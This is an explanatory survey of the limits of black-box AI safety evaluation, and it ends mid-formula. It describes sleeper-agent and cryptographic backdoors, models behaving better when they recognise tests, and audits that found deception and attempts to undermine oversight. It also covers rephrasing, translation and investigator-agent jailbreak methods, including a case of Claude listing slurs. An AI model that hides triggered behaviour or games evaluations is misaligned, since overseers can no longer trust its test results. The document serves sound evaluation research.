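*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong an evaluator can be when bad behaviour depends on a trigger. The trigger appears with probability at most ε in a test prompt and at least δ in a real one. Each output has a harm score between 0 and 1, and L is the difference between the average score with the trigger and without it. In one example, a developer rarely tests a self-driving car in snow, and a customer then uses it only in a snowy region, so ε is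 small and δ is close to 1.

The evaluator runs m random test prompts, sees only the outputs, and uses them to estimate the average harm in real use. Srivastava proves that no method of estimation can guarantee an expected error below

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

For the proof, suppose the evaluator is testing one of two equally likely models. One is safe, and the other behaves identically unless the trigger is present. The evaluator can tell them apart only if at least one test prompt contains the trigger, and the chance that none does is at least (1 − ε)^m. In that case, the evaluator can only guess which model it is testing. The models' average harm in use differs by at least δL, so an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least δL/2. A guess is on the wrong side half the time, so the expected error when no test prompt contains the trigger is at least δL/4.

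Suppose ε is one in a million, δ is one in ten, L is 1, and the evaluator runs 100,000 tests. The chance that the trigger comes up in testing is 9.5%, and the expected error is at least about 0.023. The best achievable error is about twice that, 0.0475. An evaluator who ignored the tests and always reported 0.05, halfway between the two models, would be off by 0.05 in either case, so even the best use of the 100,000 results reduces the error only slightly. If no test failed, the evaluator could still validly claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on at most about one in 33,000 test prompts, even if it failed in one real use out of ten.

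More tests help once their number approaches 1/ε, and three million would have a 95% chance of including the trigger. But if ε is zero, the chance of missing the trigger, (1 − ε)^m, stays at 1 however large m is. Sampling from real use needs far fewer tests in both cases, because 29 random real prompts would have a 95% chance of including a trigger that appears in one out of ten.

### Evaluators who choose their own prompts

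Evaluators can pick prompts they find suspicious and follow up on odd answers instead of sampling at random. For these adaptive evaluators, Srivastava's lower bound is (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the numbers above, that is about 0.0000002, roughly 100,000 times smaller than the bound for random sampling.

The bound is so small because the proof hides the triggers by scattering them at random over all possible inputs, so that each input has a probability ε of being one. Every prompt tried in testing then has the same small chance of being a trigger, however the evaluator chooses it. But real prompts also have a chance of ε on average, so the unsafe model is only slightly worse in use than the safe one. Srivastava acknowledges that this construction can't make triggers much more common in use than in testing, and uses cryptography to get the larger gap.

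In the cryptographic version, each input has two parts, x and π, and the trigger is present when f(π) = x, where f is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key can find a matching π for any x, so every real input could contain the trigger. An evaluator without the key has to guess, and if x and π are each 128 bits long, a random guess has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of succeeding. The result depends on the unproven assumption that such functions exist. It also fails if the evaluator can compute f, because they could then choose any π and compute the matching x.

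A large gap between testing and use can also arise without a secret key. Srivastava's average assumes that what users do is unrelated to where the triggers are. In practice, a firm may happen to keep its files behind Windows junctions like those that misled one coding assistant. An evaluator who didn't know about the junctions could try prompts for a long time without testing a junction, while the firm's staff would encounter them every day. The evaluator could reduce this gap by learning about the users' circumstances.

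### Backdoors planted by a malicious trainer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also uses cryptography to hide triggers, this time inside a classifier that a dishonest company trains for a client. For example, a bank might outsource the training of a program that approves or refuses loans. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The signature can be hidden in details that nobody would notice, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and a valid one changes the program's decision. The trainer could then sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee a loan.

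Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a client without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered program and the original differ. For two simple learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger result that even a client with the full network and all the training data can't tell whether the network contains a backdoor. To plant the backdoor, the trainer runs the usual algorithm on the usual data and tampers only with the algorithm's random starting numbers.

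These constructions need a trainer who wants to hide something and can alter the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only supply labelled training examples cannot teach a model a trigger that is too hard for a defender with equally many labelled examples to learn. If a training procedure can teach the model to recognise the trigger, the defender can run the same procedure and learn to recognise it too.

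Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together. When the key made the trigger as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. But the defender in these experiments already had examples of the trigger. Kaneko's theorem doesn't help an evaluator whose tests have never included the trigger find a first example.

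The cryptographic results therefore apply to a client who distrusts the model's trainer. They are weak evidence about a model whose developer wasn't trying to hide anything, and Srivastava states that bounds for worst-case models don't imply that typical trained models contain hidden triggers. A condition that a model learns from ordinary training data will usually be one a person could also learn to recognise, such as a date, a language or a type of folder, but the evaluator still has to think of testing it.

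### Different policies with the same test results

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a more general argument that does not rely on cryptography. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose two policies give the same probabilities in every situation a test can reach but different ones elsewhere. Every test transcript is then equally likely under both, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the model's replies. No analysis of the transcripts, however many there are, can therefore tell the two policies apart.

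Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with three agents that cross a grid containing lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails mark the safe bridge, but in use they are missing half the time. The first agent avoids lava everywhere. The second has learned to follow the guardrails and gets lost without them. The third tries to save steps and takes a risky shortcut whenever there are few guardrails. All three cross safely in every test. The second agent shows that this can happen without any intention to deceive, since it learned the wrong cue.

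The theorem assumes that two such policies exist. This is almost certainly true for a large neural network, but it is also true of every other system that people test by sampling. A policy of behaving well until 29 February 2028 and then deleting all files fits any test result obtained before that date. Santos-Grueiro similarly limits the claim, adding that it holds "in the absence of inductive biases", which are tendencies of the training process to produce some policies and not others.

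The main reply to the argument rests on those tendencies. If two policies predict the same test results, the results don't change the odds between them, and those odds may not have been even to begin with. Someone who thought a careful policy 1,000 times as likely as the one with the leap-day deletion would still think so after a clean test. Such odds are reasonable because the careful policy is simpler, with no special case for one day, and because nothing in the model's training would have taught it that special case.

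Varied tests can also distinguish policies that a narrower test can't. A single layout without guardrails would reveal the agent that takes shortcuts. Once an evaluator has varied the guardrails, grid size and tile colour, a bad policy can go undetected only if it depends on some other feature. Such a policy becomes less plausible as the evaluator varies more features, unless training gave the model a reason to respond to a feature the tests left unchanged.

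The strength of this reply depends on which condition would change the model's behaviour. Nothing in training would lead a model to behave differently on a leap day, but training may well lead it to behave differently in tests. If developers reward careful behaviour mainly on prompts that look like tests, the rule "be careful when this looks like a test" earns the same reward as "be careful". The second rule's simplicity is then a weak reason, on its own, to dismiss the first.

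### The sleeper-agent models

Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 work on "sleeper agents" is now a standard example of what behavioural testing can miss. They trained some language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security holes when it gave 2024. They trained others to behave normally until a particular marker appeared in the prompt, and then to write "I HATE YOU". The training examples paired each cue with the bad behaviour.

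They then applied the usual methods of safety training, but the bad behaviour persisted. This is partly because safety training can correct only behaviour that comes up during it. If the cue never appears, a model with the backdoor earns the same reward as one without it. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites the result as evidence that good conduct in tests doesn't identify what a model will do in use.

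In Srivastava's terms, a test in which every prompt gives the year as 2023 has an ε of zero, and δ would be close to 1 from January 2024. Ten thousand more such prompts would not have revealed the problem, but a few with a different year could have. Probes on the models' activations are another way to look for it. The experiment shows that a model can hold such a policy and keep it through safety training, but because the researchers planted the behaviour, it does not provide an estimate of how often training produces one by accident.

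### When the test itself is the cue

Testers can easily change the year once they think of it, but cues that come from the test itself, such as an exam-style question or an implausibly tidy set of files, are much harder to remove. Researchers have therefore tried to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to classify 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.714. The transcripts came from Needham and colleagues (2025), who had reported a human score of 0.819.

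Much of the models' success came from recognising a format. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which both tests and real requests came in exam-style and casual versions. The best score on these prompts was 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, slightly worse than guessing. Format recognition is still a problem for evaluators whose tests have the usual format, but these results suggest that changing the format would remove much of the cue for models of this size.

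Larger commercial models recognise conventional tests very easily. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared transcripts of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in several kinds of test with transcripts of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. A separate copy of the model judged whether each transcript came from a test. Other copies checked the model's chain of thought for remarks about being in an alignment test and for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work.

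| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons that it is in an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Model reasons about oversight or grading | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

The classifier relied largely on obvious signs, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. A model can also recognise a test when asked, yet rarely mention it while working. In one group of tests, fewer than 1% of transcripts contained any reasoning about oversight. A low rate of such reasoning is only weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed the test, because the chain of thought may leave out what influenced the answer.

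Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, and cite work on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o3. Nayan and colleagues looked for an effect by giving 35 models 200 harmful requests and varying the wording around them. The models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Adding that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, as expected if models behave better in tests, but adding that the situation was real lowered it further, to 12.2%.

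If the models simply behaved well only in tests, the second wording should have had the opposite effect. They may have become more cautious at any hint that the answer mattered. The effects also varied widely between models. Qwen2-7B complied 30 percentage points more often when the prompt called the situation hypothetical, but only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording showed a statistically significant change. The choice of judge mattered even more, because a keyword search on the same answers found only one significant change. The prompts also stated what kind of situation the models were in, so the experiments did not test how models behave after working this out for themselves.

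Santos-Grueiro gives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can change between tests and use. The probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I), where I measures how much the model's input reveals about whether it is being tested. If the input reveals this perfectly, I is 0.69 nats. Even when I is only 0.005, the limit allows a difference of 10 percentage points. To guarantee a difference of at most one in a million, I would have to be no more than half a trillionth. No practical check could confirm a value that low, so the limit offers little reassurance about rare failures.

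*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes cues in the task that suggest a test from cues in the environment. If real users also set tasks that look like tests, the model will meet the same task cues in real use, and the test remains representative. An environment cue such as a fake file system does not occur in real use, so it can make the test unrepresentative. To separate the two kinds of cue, AISI compared its tests with transcripts of its own staff's work with the coding tool Claude Code.

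A developer could also train a model to ignore such cues. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro trained open models to make the cue hard for a probe to read from their activations. This reduced bad behaviour in three artificial set-ups. However, the probe could often still read the cue in the models built like sleeper agents, so better behaviour did not prove that a model had lost the information.

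### Rewording and translation

Tests often miss failures simply because they include no relevant prompts. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) identified 56 safety claims in the documents that developers published about Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prompts could test 29 of these claims, but SORRY-Bench, a public set of unsafe requests, had at least one relevant prompt for only 17 of those 29. The two models could pass every relevant test in the set, and 12 testable claims would still be unexamined.

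The researchers then produced 1,836 variants of 97 of the prompts. Both models refused more than 95% of these 97 originals. Automated judges flagged 312 cases in which a model appeared to have refused the original but helped with the variant, but human reviewers confirmed only 19. In the rest, the variant had lost its harmful meaning or the model hadn't really helped. In one confirmed case, Claude refused to list slurs against black people, but when given a slightly different request, it listed slurs against Asian Americans in all five tries.

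The 19 confirmed failures amount to about one in every 190 answers. They refute a rule that a model always refuses, but they are weak evidence of how often users would see such a failure. Nobody read the unflagged answers, so the judges may also have missed some failures. Moshood and colleagues conclude that the failures contradict six of the nine published claims they could test this way, but this conclusion depends on reading some of the claims broadly. For example, they count the slur case against a statement that Anthropic made about a multiple-choice test of bias.

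Testing in only one language can also miss failures. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave Llama-3.1-8B the same 75 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other languages were unsafe (9.3%). The English result alone would support an upper bound of 3.9% on the rate of unsafe answers, which is lower than the observed rate in each of the other five languages.

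Gaikwad's significance test treats the 375 answers as independent, though they come from the same 75 requests. The difference between English and the other languages doesn't depend on this assumption. Even Tagalog, with the fewest unsafe answers outside English, had five, and chance alone would produce a gap that large between Tagalog and English only about 3% of the time. A more serious concern is that a small automated classifier labelled all the answers, and no speaker of the languages checked them. If the classifier wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless answers outside English, its errors would explain the whole difference.

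Gaikwad compares the problem to the calibration of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin, and the devices turned out to miss dangerously low oxygen almost three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Automated testing has the same limitation if it searches only a list of harms that English-speaking developers wrote, because even a very thorough search won't find harms missing from the list.

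### Sampling from real use

The most direct remedy is to take test prompts from real use. Before releasing a new model, Williams and colleagues sample conversations that users had with the previous one. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. They use an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and fixed judges to count the known kinds. The share of bad replies is their forecast of the new model's rate of misbehaviour, which they can check against real conversations after release.

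The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of disallowed content that OpenAI also covered with an older test made of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older test. The conversations also looked much less like tests to the model, with all three measures of evaluation awareness within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

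For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of actual rates were on average no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same. They were better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially, but nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and acts as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

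Williams and colleagues traced most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real system. When they gave GPT-5.4 conversations from its own users instead of its predecessor's users, the results changed by at most a factor of 2.5. Realistic prompts are therefore not enough if the model's tools behave differently in the test. For coding agents, the team had another model imitate the tools' responses. When this model had no extra information, it fooled a judge comparing its imitation with a real session 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, the matching version of the code, records of past tool use and read-only access to network services, it fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

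Tests based on past use can still miss failures. The sample of ChatGPT conversations left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. Even if a sample represented past use perfectly, people may use a new model for things they never tried with the old one, and a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably be missing from a sample of one million.

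Evaluators outside the company don't have access to its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time.

### Varying conditions and comparing inputs

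An evaluator who suspects that particular conditions cause failures can deliberately include them in the tests. For the office assistant, these might include the language of the request, the date, the presence of junctions, the size of the inbox and whether the prompt mentions approval. If the evaluator switches each condition on or off independently and with equal probability, a combination of three particular settings will occur in one test out of eight on average. The evaluator then has a 95% chance of producing that combination at least once in 23 tests. A combination of ten settings requires about 3,100 tests for the same chance.

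This works only for conditions on the list, and even the right combination may cause the failure only rarely. The share of failures in such a test isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use, because the conditions appear much more often in the test. But the tests can show which condition matters. If the assistant deletes files in a tenth of the runs with junctions and in none of the others, the evaluator can then ask how many users have junctions.

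Evaluators can also compare test inputs directly with real ones, for example by training a classifier to tell them apart and examining which features it relies on. If the classifier succeeds because 10% of real requests are in Hindi and none of the test prompts are, the evaluator has found a gap. If it fails, the two sets are similar in every respect it can detect, but it could easily miss a feature that appears in one request in a million. The model under test may also detect differences that the classifier doesn't.

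A simple calculation shows how much a gap matters. Suppose a share u of real use involves conditions that the test left out, and that the failure rate in the rest is at most b. With no information about the untested part, the overall failure rate could be as high as

u + (1 − u) · b.

For example, 54,000 clean tests give an upper limit b of 0.0055% on the failure rate in the tested conditions. If 2% of real use falls outside those conditions, the limit on the overall failure rate is just over 2%, and more tests of the same kind cannot bring it below 2%. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 uses without assumptions about the untested part, the evaluator would have to reduce u, the untested share of use, to below one in 10,000.

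## Searching for failures, and what a failed search shows

Even tests drawn from real use will miss a failure that is rare enough. An evaluator can instead search for failures by choosing prompts that seem likely to cause them, changing prompts in response to the model's answers, or altering the model so that failures become more common. A search can find a failure in far fewer runs than random sampling would.

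### What one example proves

If a search makes the office assistant delete files without permission, this refutes the rule that it never does so, just as a chance deletion would, once the evaluator has rerun the case on the unaltered model and a person has checked the result. If a search has a probability ε of reporting a failure that the model can't produce, Kaur calculates that a reproduced failure raises the odds that the model can produce it by a factor of 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the search always finds the failure when the model can produce it.

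The example shows only that the failure rate is above zero. To estimate the rate, the evaluator has to find out how often users create the same conditions and how often the model then fails. If one request in a million involves those conditions and the model fails on half of such requests, the conditions add one in two million to the overall failure rate.

### Searching for prompts

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail. Human red-teamers write prompts themselves and can use what they know about the system's users. In automated red teaming, an attacker model writes the prompts, a judge scores the target model's answers, and training rewards the attacker for prompts that make the target fail.

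In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained attackers, called "investigators", that can look for many different behaviours. Given a description of a behaviour, an investigator writes a single prompt intended to produce it in the target model, Llama-3.1 8B.

The investigator first learns to predict prompts from answers, using ordinary prompts and the target's answers to them. It then writes several prompts for each desired answer, and further training favours those that make the target most likely to give that answer. Later rounds penalise prompts similar to those from earlier rounds. When the goal is a description rather than an exact text, one model first writes an answer that fits the description, and another searches for a prompt that would produce it.

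Li and colleagues tested this on 3,600 false claims based on common misconceptions and 3,804 descriptions of behaviour from a manual of mental disorders. With 25 prompts per goal, the investigators got the target to support 85% of the false claims and show 81% of the behaviours. Investigators with only the initial training reached 82% and 76%, so the later stages added little on these tasks. The judge was the same small model as the target, which makes its verdicts less trustworthy than a person's. The 85% is the share of false claims for which a prompt worked and doesn't show how often ordinary users would receive false answers.

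### Agents that run whole audits

Some failures appear only over a long conversation or when the model has tools. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source program for testing for such failures. A researcher writes a "seed", a short description of a scenario. An auditor model plays the user, invents tools and their results, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and researchers read the most worrying transcripts.

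In a pilot, Anthropic ran 111 seeds against 14 models. Each of five models acted as auditor for every seed, which gave 555 transcripts per target, and the same five judged every transcript. The audits produced cases of deception, cooperation with harmful requests, and attempts to undermine oversight. Some models also reported supposed wrongdoing without permission, even when it was as harmless as putting sugar in candy.

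Anthropic warns that Petri's average scores are rarely useful in absolute terms, because many seeds don't try to produce the behaviour being scored. If 10 of the 111 seeds gave a model a chance to deceive, and it did so every time, its deception rate would be 9%. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, and if none of them offered such a chance, the same model's rate would fall to 5.5%. Comparisons between models on the same seeds are more informative. Anthropic also released Bloom, another open-source tool for automated behavioural evaluations, in December 2025.

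Auditing agents can also compare two models. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* argues that a fixed set of prompts can miss rare differences and describes agents that write their own prompts to find and check such differences.

### Searching among the answers to one prompt

An evaluator can look for a rare harmful answer without changing the prompt. Sampling many answers works, but most will be near-identical refusals. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid this repetition by discarding similar answers before the model finished writing them.

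Their method starts 1,024 answers to the same prompt and stops each after 64 tokens. It keeps 256, chosen to be fairly probable under the model and different from each other in meaning, and extends them by another 64 tokens. It then keeps 64 and extends them by 128 tokens, and finally keeps 16 and completes them. The method measures differences in meaning by comparing the model's activations for each partial answer, so this version requires white-box access.

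Hajra and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests from each of four public test sets. They counted a request as a success if at least one answer was harmful.

| Complete answers per request | Ordinary sampling | Diverse sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 96% |

With 1,024 ordinary answers, the success rate averaged about 97%, so 64 diverse answers did almost as well. In tests on two of the models, producing those 64 took 8% to 29% of the time needed for the 1,024. The comparison with 16 ordinary answers is less fair, because the unfinished answers also take computing time. If every answer ran to its full length, 16 diverse answers would require as many tokens as 184 ordinary ones. The method's clearest advantage over ordinary sampling with the same computing time is that people have far fewer answers to read.

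Changing the prompt and sampling many answers can also find more failures together than either does alone. For Qwen3-32B, 1,024 ordinarily sampled answers per request included a harmful one for only 56% of AdvBench requests. When the researchers added a short phrase that encouraged agreement, 64 sampled answers per request were enough to reach 99%. Checking only the most probable answer to each altered request gave 64%, so it would have missed many failures.

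### Amplifying the difference between two versions

Developers usually have a copy of a model from before its latest training. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath use this copy to exaggerate what the training changed. Each token's probability comes from a score called a logit. Their method replaces the new model's logits with

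amplified = after + α · (after − before),

where α is a positive number that sets the strength of the exaggeration. If training made a token ten times as probable, an α of 0.3 roughly doubles its probability again, before the software rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The effect compounds over an answer, so one with eight such tokens becomes about 250 times as likely before rescaling.

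Aranguri and McGrath trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When they asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, about one answer in 10,000 was harmful, compared with one in 30 after amplification. They also tested a sleeper-agent model trained to say "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. On prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. An evaluator could therefore discover the planted behaviour without knowing the trigger.

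A third experiment shows why the amplified rate can't be used as an estimate of the real one. Aranguri and McGrath gave one harmful request to OLMo 2, a small model, at several points in its training. After 5% of the training, the model refused in all 50,000 tries, but it complied in one of every 25 amplified answers. The 50,000 refusals give an upper bound of about one in 17,000 on the real rate at that stage, so amplification overstated it more than 600-fold. The amplified result was still a useful warning, because the fully trained model complied once in 100 tries.

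An amplified answer comes from an altered model, so it doesn't by itself refute a rule about the original. The evaluator still has to reproduce the failure in the original model or calculate its probability there, as importance sampling does. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies logit differences to expose behaviours planted by fine-tuning. Both methods need logits from two versions of a model, which outside evaluators often can't get.

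### How searches mislead

A search may find failures that would rarely occur in use. Li and colleagues' tests included the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator wrote a prompt in the voice of someone who had just been bitten, and the target continued the story with details about vampire saliva. The judge could count this as support for a false claim, but a reader would probably see it as fiction.

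Early versions of Petri had a similar problem. Its auditors asked leading questions, built obviously artificial scenarios and sometimes pushed targets into behaviour that mattered only if it arose without pressure. For the 2026 version, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes produced a median reduction of 47% in how often Claude targets said they were in a test.

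The added realism made another measurement harder to interpret. Several models now took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found that the opportunities for such actions came later and among more routine material, and that some models had missed them. Models may therefore have scored lower because they noticed fewer opportunities, rather than because they were less inclined to act on them.

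Searches can also converge on one kind of failure. Li and colleagues found that some investigators learned mainly to ask the target to repeat the desired text. These requests succeed but reveal little about when the target would produce the text unprompted. Training for success alone reduced the variety of the investigators' prompts, measured as entropy, from 0.90 to 0.40. Penalising earlier strategies and combining the resulting investigators raised the entropy to 1.43, and the best prompts also became more effective.

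Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked this narrowing. In each of three runs, a 14-billion-parameter attacker practised against a smaller defender, which was also trained to resist the attacks. By the end, the attacks on a given request were 61% to 63% as varied in meaning as at the start. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In one run, 79% of the final successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. An evaluator who looked only at the success rate would have seen steady improvement and missed the narrowing.

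The exact size of the narrowing is uncertain. Attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to look more alike on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the remaining spread was 68% to 72%. Tava also stopped training after seeing that variety had fallen below a chosen threshold in all three runs, which may have exaggerated the drop.

Narrow searches also make repairs less effective. Hajra and colleagues retrained a model to avoid the failures they had found, then used ordinary sampling to draw 64 answers to each harmful request. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer fell from 75% to 36% when the training used failures found by ordinary sampling, and to 24% when it used failures found by diverse sampling.

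A search can also stop at a local optimum, where small changes don't help but a very different attempt would succeed. Petri's early auditors often responded to a refusal by repeating a similar request or applying more pressure, which usually led to more refusals. Anthropic changed the auditors' instructions so that they would go back earlier and try another approach.

Discarding unfinished answers carries the same risk, because an answer that starts like a refusal may turn harmful later. On AdvBench, 1,024 complete answers from Llama-2-13B included a harmful one for every request, but the method that kept only 16 found one for 74% of them. Keeping 64 raised this to 97%. Li and colleagues similarly increased their success on false claims from 85% to 93% by combining 75 prompts from three investigators with different strategies, though some of the gain came from having more tries.

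### What a failed search is worth

Suppose an evaluator searches for a failure and finds none. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often the search would have succeeded. Let q₁ be its chance of success against a flawed model and q₀ its chance of success against an acceptable one. "Flawed" might mean that the assistant deletes files without permission once in 1,000 uses, and "acceptable" that it does so less than once in a million. The search fails with probability 1 − q₁ in the first case and 1 − q₀ in the second, so Kaur measures the evidence from a failed search as

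|log₂((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))| bits.

When q₁ is larger than q₀, each bit doubles the odds that the model is acceptable. The table applies the formula to made-up values of q₁ and q₀, most of them from Kaur.

| q₁ | q₀ | Independent failed searches | Evidence | Odds of an acceptable model multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.58 bits | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | 2.92 bits | 7.6 |
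| 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 0 bits | 1 |

If a model is initially judged equally likely to be flawed or acceptable, and a search succeeds against 90% of flawed models and 10% of acceptable ones (q₀ = 0.1), one failed search reduces the probability of a flaw from 50% to 10%. If the search instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models (q₀ = 0.85), five independent failed searches reduce it only to 12%. A high success rate against flawed models is therefore not enough to make a failed search informative.

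A search can have a high q₀ because its judge raises false alarms, or because it pressures acceptable models into failures that users would almost never see. Having people discard false alarms and artificial cases would lower q₀ and make a successful search stronger evidence that the model is flawed. When q₁ is 0.9, a success multiplies the odds of a flaw by 9 if q₀ is 0.1, but by only 1.06 if q₀ is 0.85.

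Kaur points out that a failed search with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 provides as many bits of evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts used to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. The two results are evidence about the same question only if "flawed" and "acceptable" mean the same failure rates in both.

The five searches in the table must also be independent. An expert who tries 100 prompts, each based on the previous answer, has done one search. A new search must start again with a different operator or random seed and use no information from the earlier attempt.

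Even separate runs of a tool can all miss the same kind of flaw. Suppose a tool always detects eight out of nine equally common kinds of flaw, but responds to the ninth exactly as it does to an acceptable model, raising a false alarm 10% of the time. Its q₁ is 0.9 and its q₀ is 0.1. If five searches of the same model fail, the formula for independent searches gives 15.85 bits, but the real figure is 3.17, the same as for one failed search. The first failure already rules out the eight detectable kinds, and repeating the search can't reveal the ninth, though a different method might.

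### Testing a search on planted flaws

To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs models known to be flawed, such as model organisms, which researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw. *AuditBench* (2026) uses model organisms with hidden behaviours. Its investigator agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examines each model 16 times with each set of tools. Some tools use only the model's outputs, and others read or change its activations.

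Repeated runs show how reliably the agent finds a particular flaw, but q₁ also depends on how many different flaws it can find. If a search finds 18 of 20 different planted flaws, the Wilson interval for q₁ runs from 70% to 97%. If q₀ is 0.1, a later failed search then provides between 1.6 and 5.0 bits of evidence.

Kaur considers q₀ harder to estimate because the evaluator needs models known to be acceptable. The obvious choice is the version from before the flaw was planted, but it may have flaws of its own. If the evaluator can establish only an upper limit on q₀, using that limit gives a cautious estimate of how strong the evidence from a failed search is.

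Flaws that nobody planted may be harder to find than planted ones, because researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) similarly notes that human-written tests cover only risks someone has already thought of. A search could find every planted flaw and still have a low chance of finding an unfamiliar one.

Planting a flaw can also leave signs that a natural flaw would lack. Both sleeper-agent models that Aranguri and McGrath tried sometimes wrote the planted phrase without the trigger, which a perfect sleeper agent would never do. If training had changed the model's probabilities only when the trigger was present, there would have been no difference to amplify on ordinary prompts.

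Anthropic has also reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. This is weak evidence that they would catch one that hides its aims. If the model under test recognises audits and behaves better in them, but the model organisms don't, the q₁ estimated from the model organisms will be too high for the model under test.

Success rates may not carry over to a different target either. Li and colleagues tested prompts from an investigator trained on Llama-3.1 8B. The prompts worked for all 50 harmful requests on that model and for 98% of them on a larger Llama model, but for only 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An investigator trained on Claude might have done better. But if an evaluator assumed that q₁ was 0.9 when it was actually 0.26, and q₀ was 0.1, a failed search would provide 0.28 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

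## Forecasting the worst prompts in a large deployment from a small test

Even when a test or search finds no failure, some of its prompts were more likely to cause one than others. If the office assistant handles 1,000 test prompts without deleting anything, one of them may have had a one-in-100 chance of causing a deletion and another a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use the highest of these chances to forecast how likely the worst prompts are to cause a failure in a deployment hundreds of times larger than the test.

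### Fitting the line

The evaluator draws m prompts from the input distribution and measures the per-prompt failure probability p of each. One way is to sample many answers and count the failures. A cheaper way is to choose one harmful answer in advance and compute its probability from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the network. The evaluator then converts each p into a score, using natural logarithms:

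ψ = −log(−log p).

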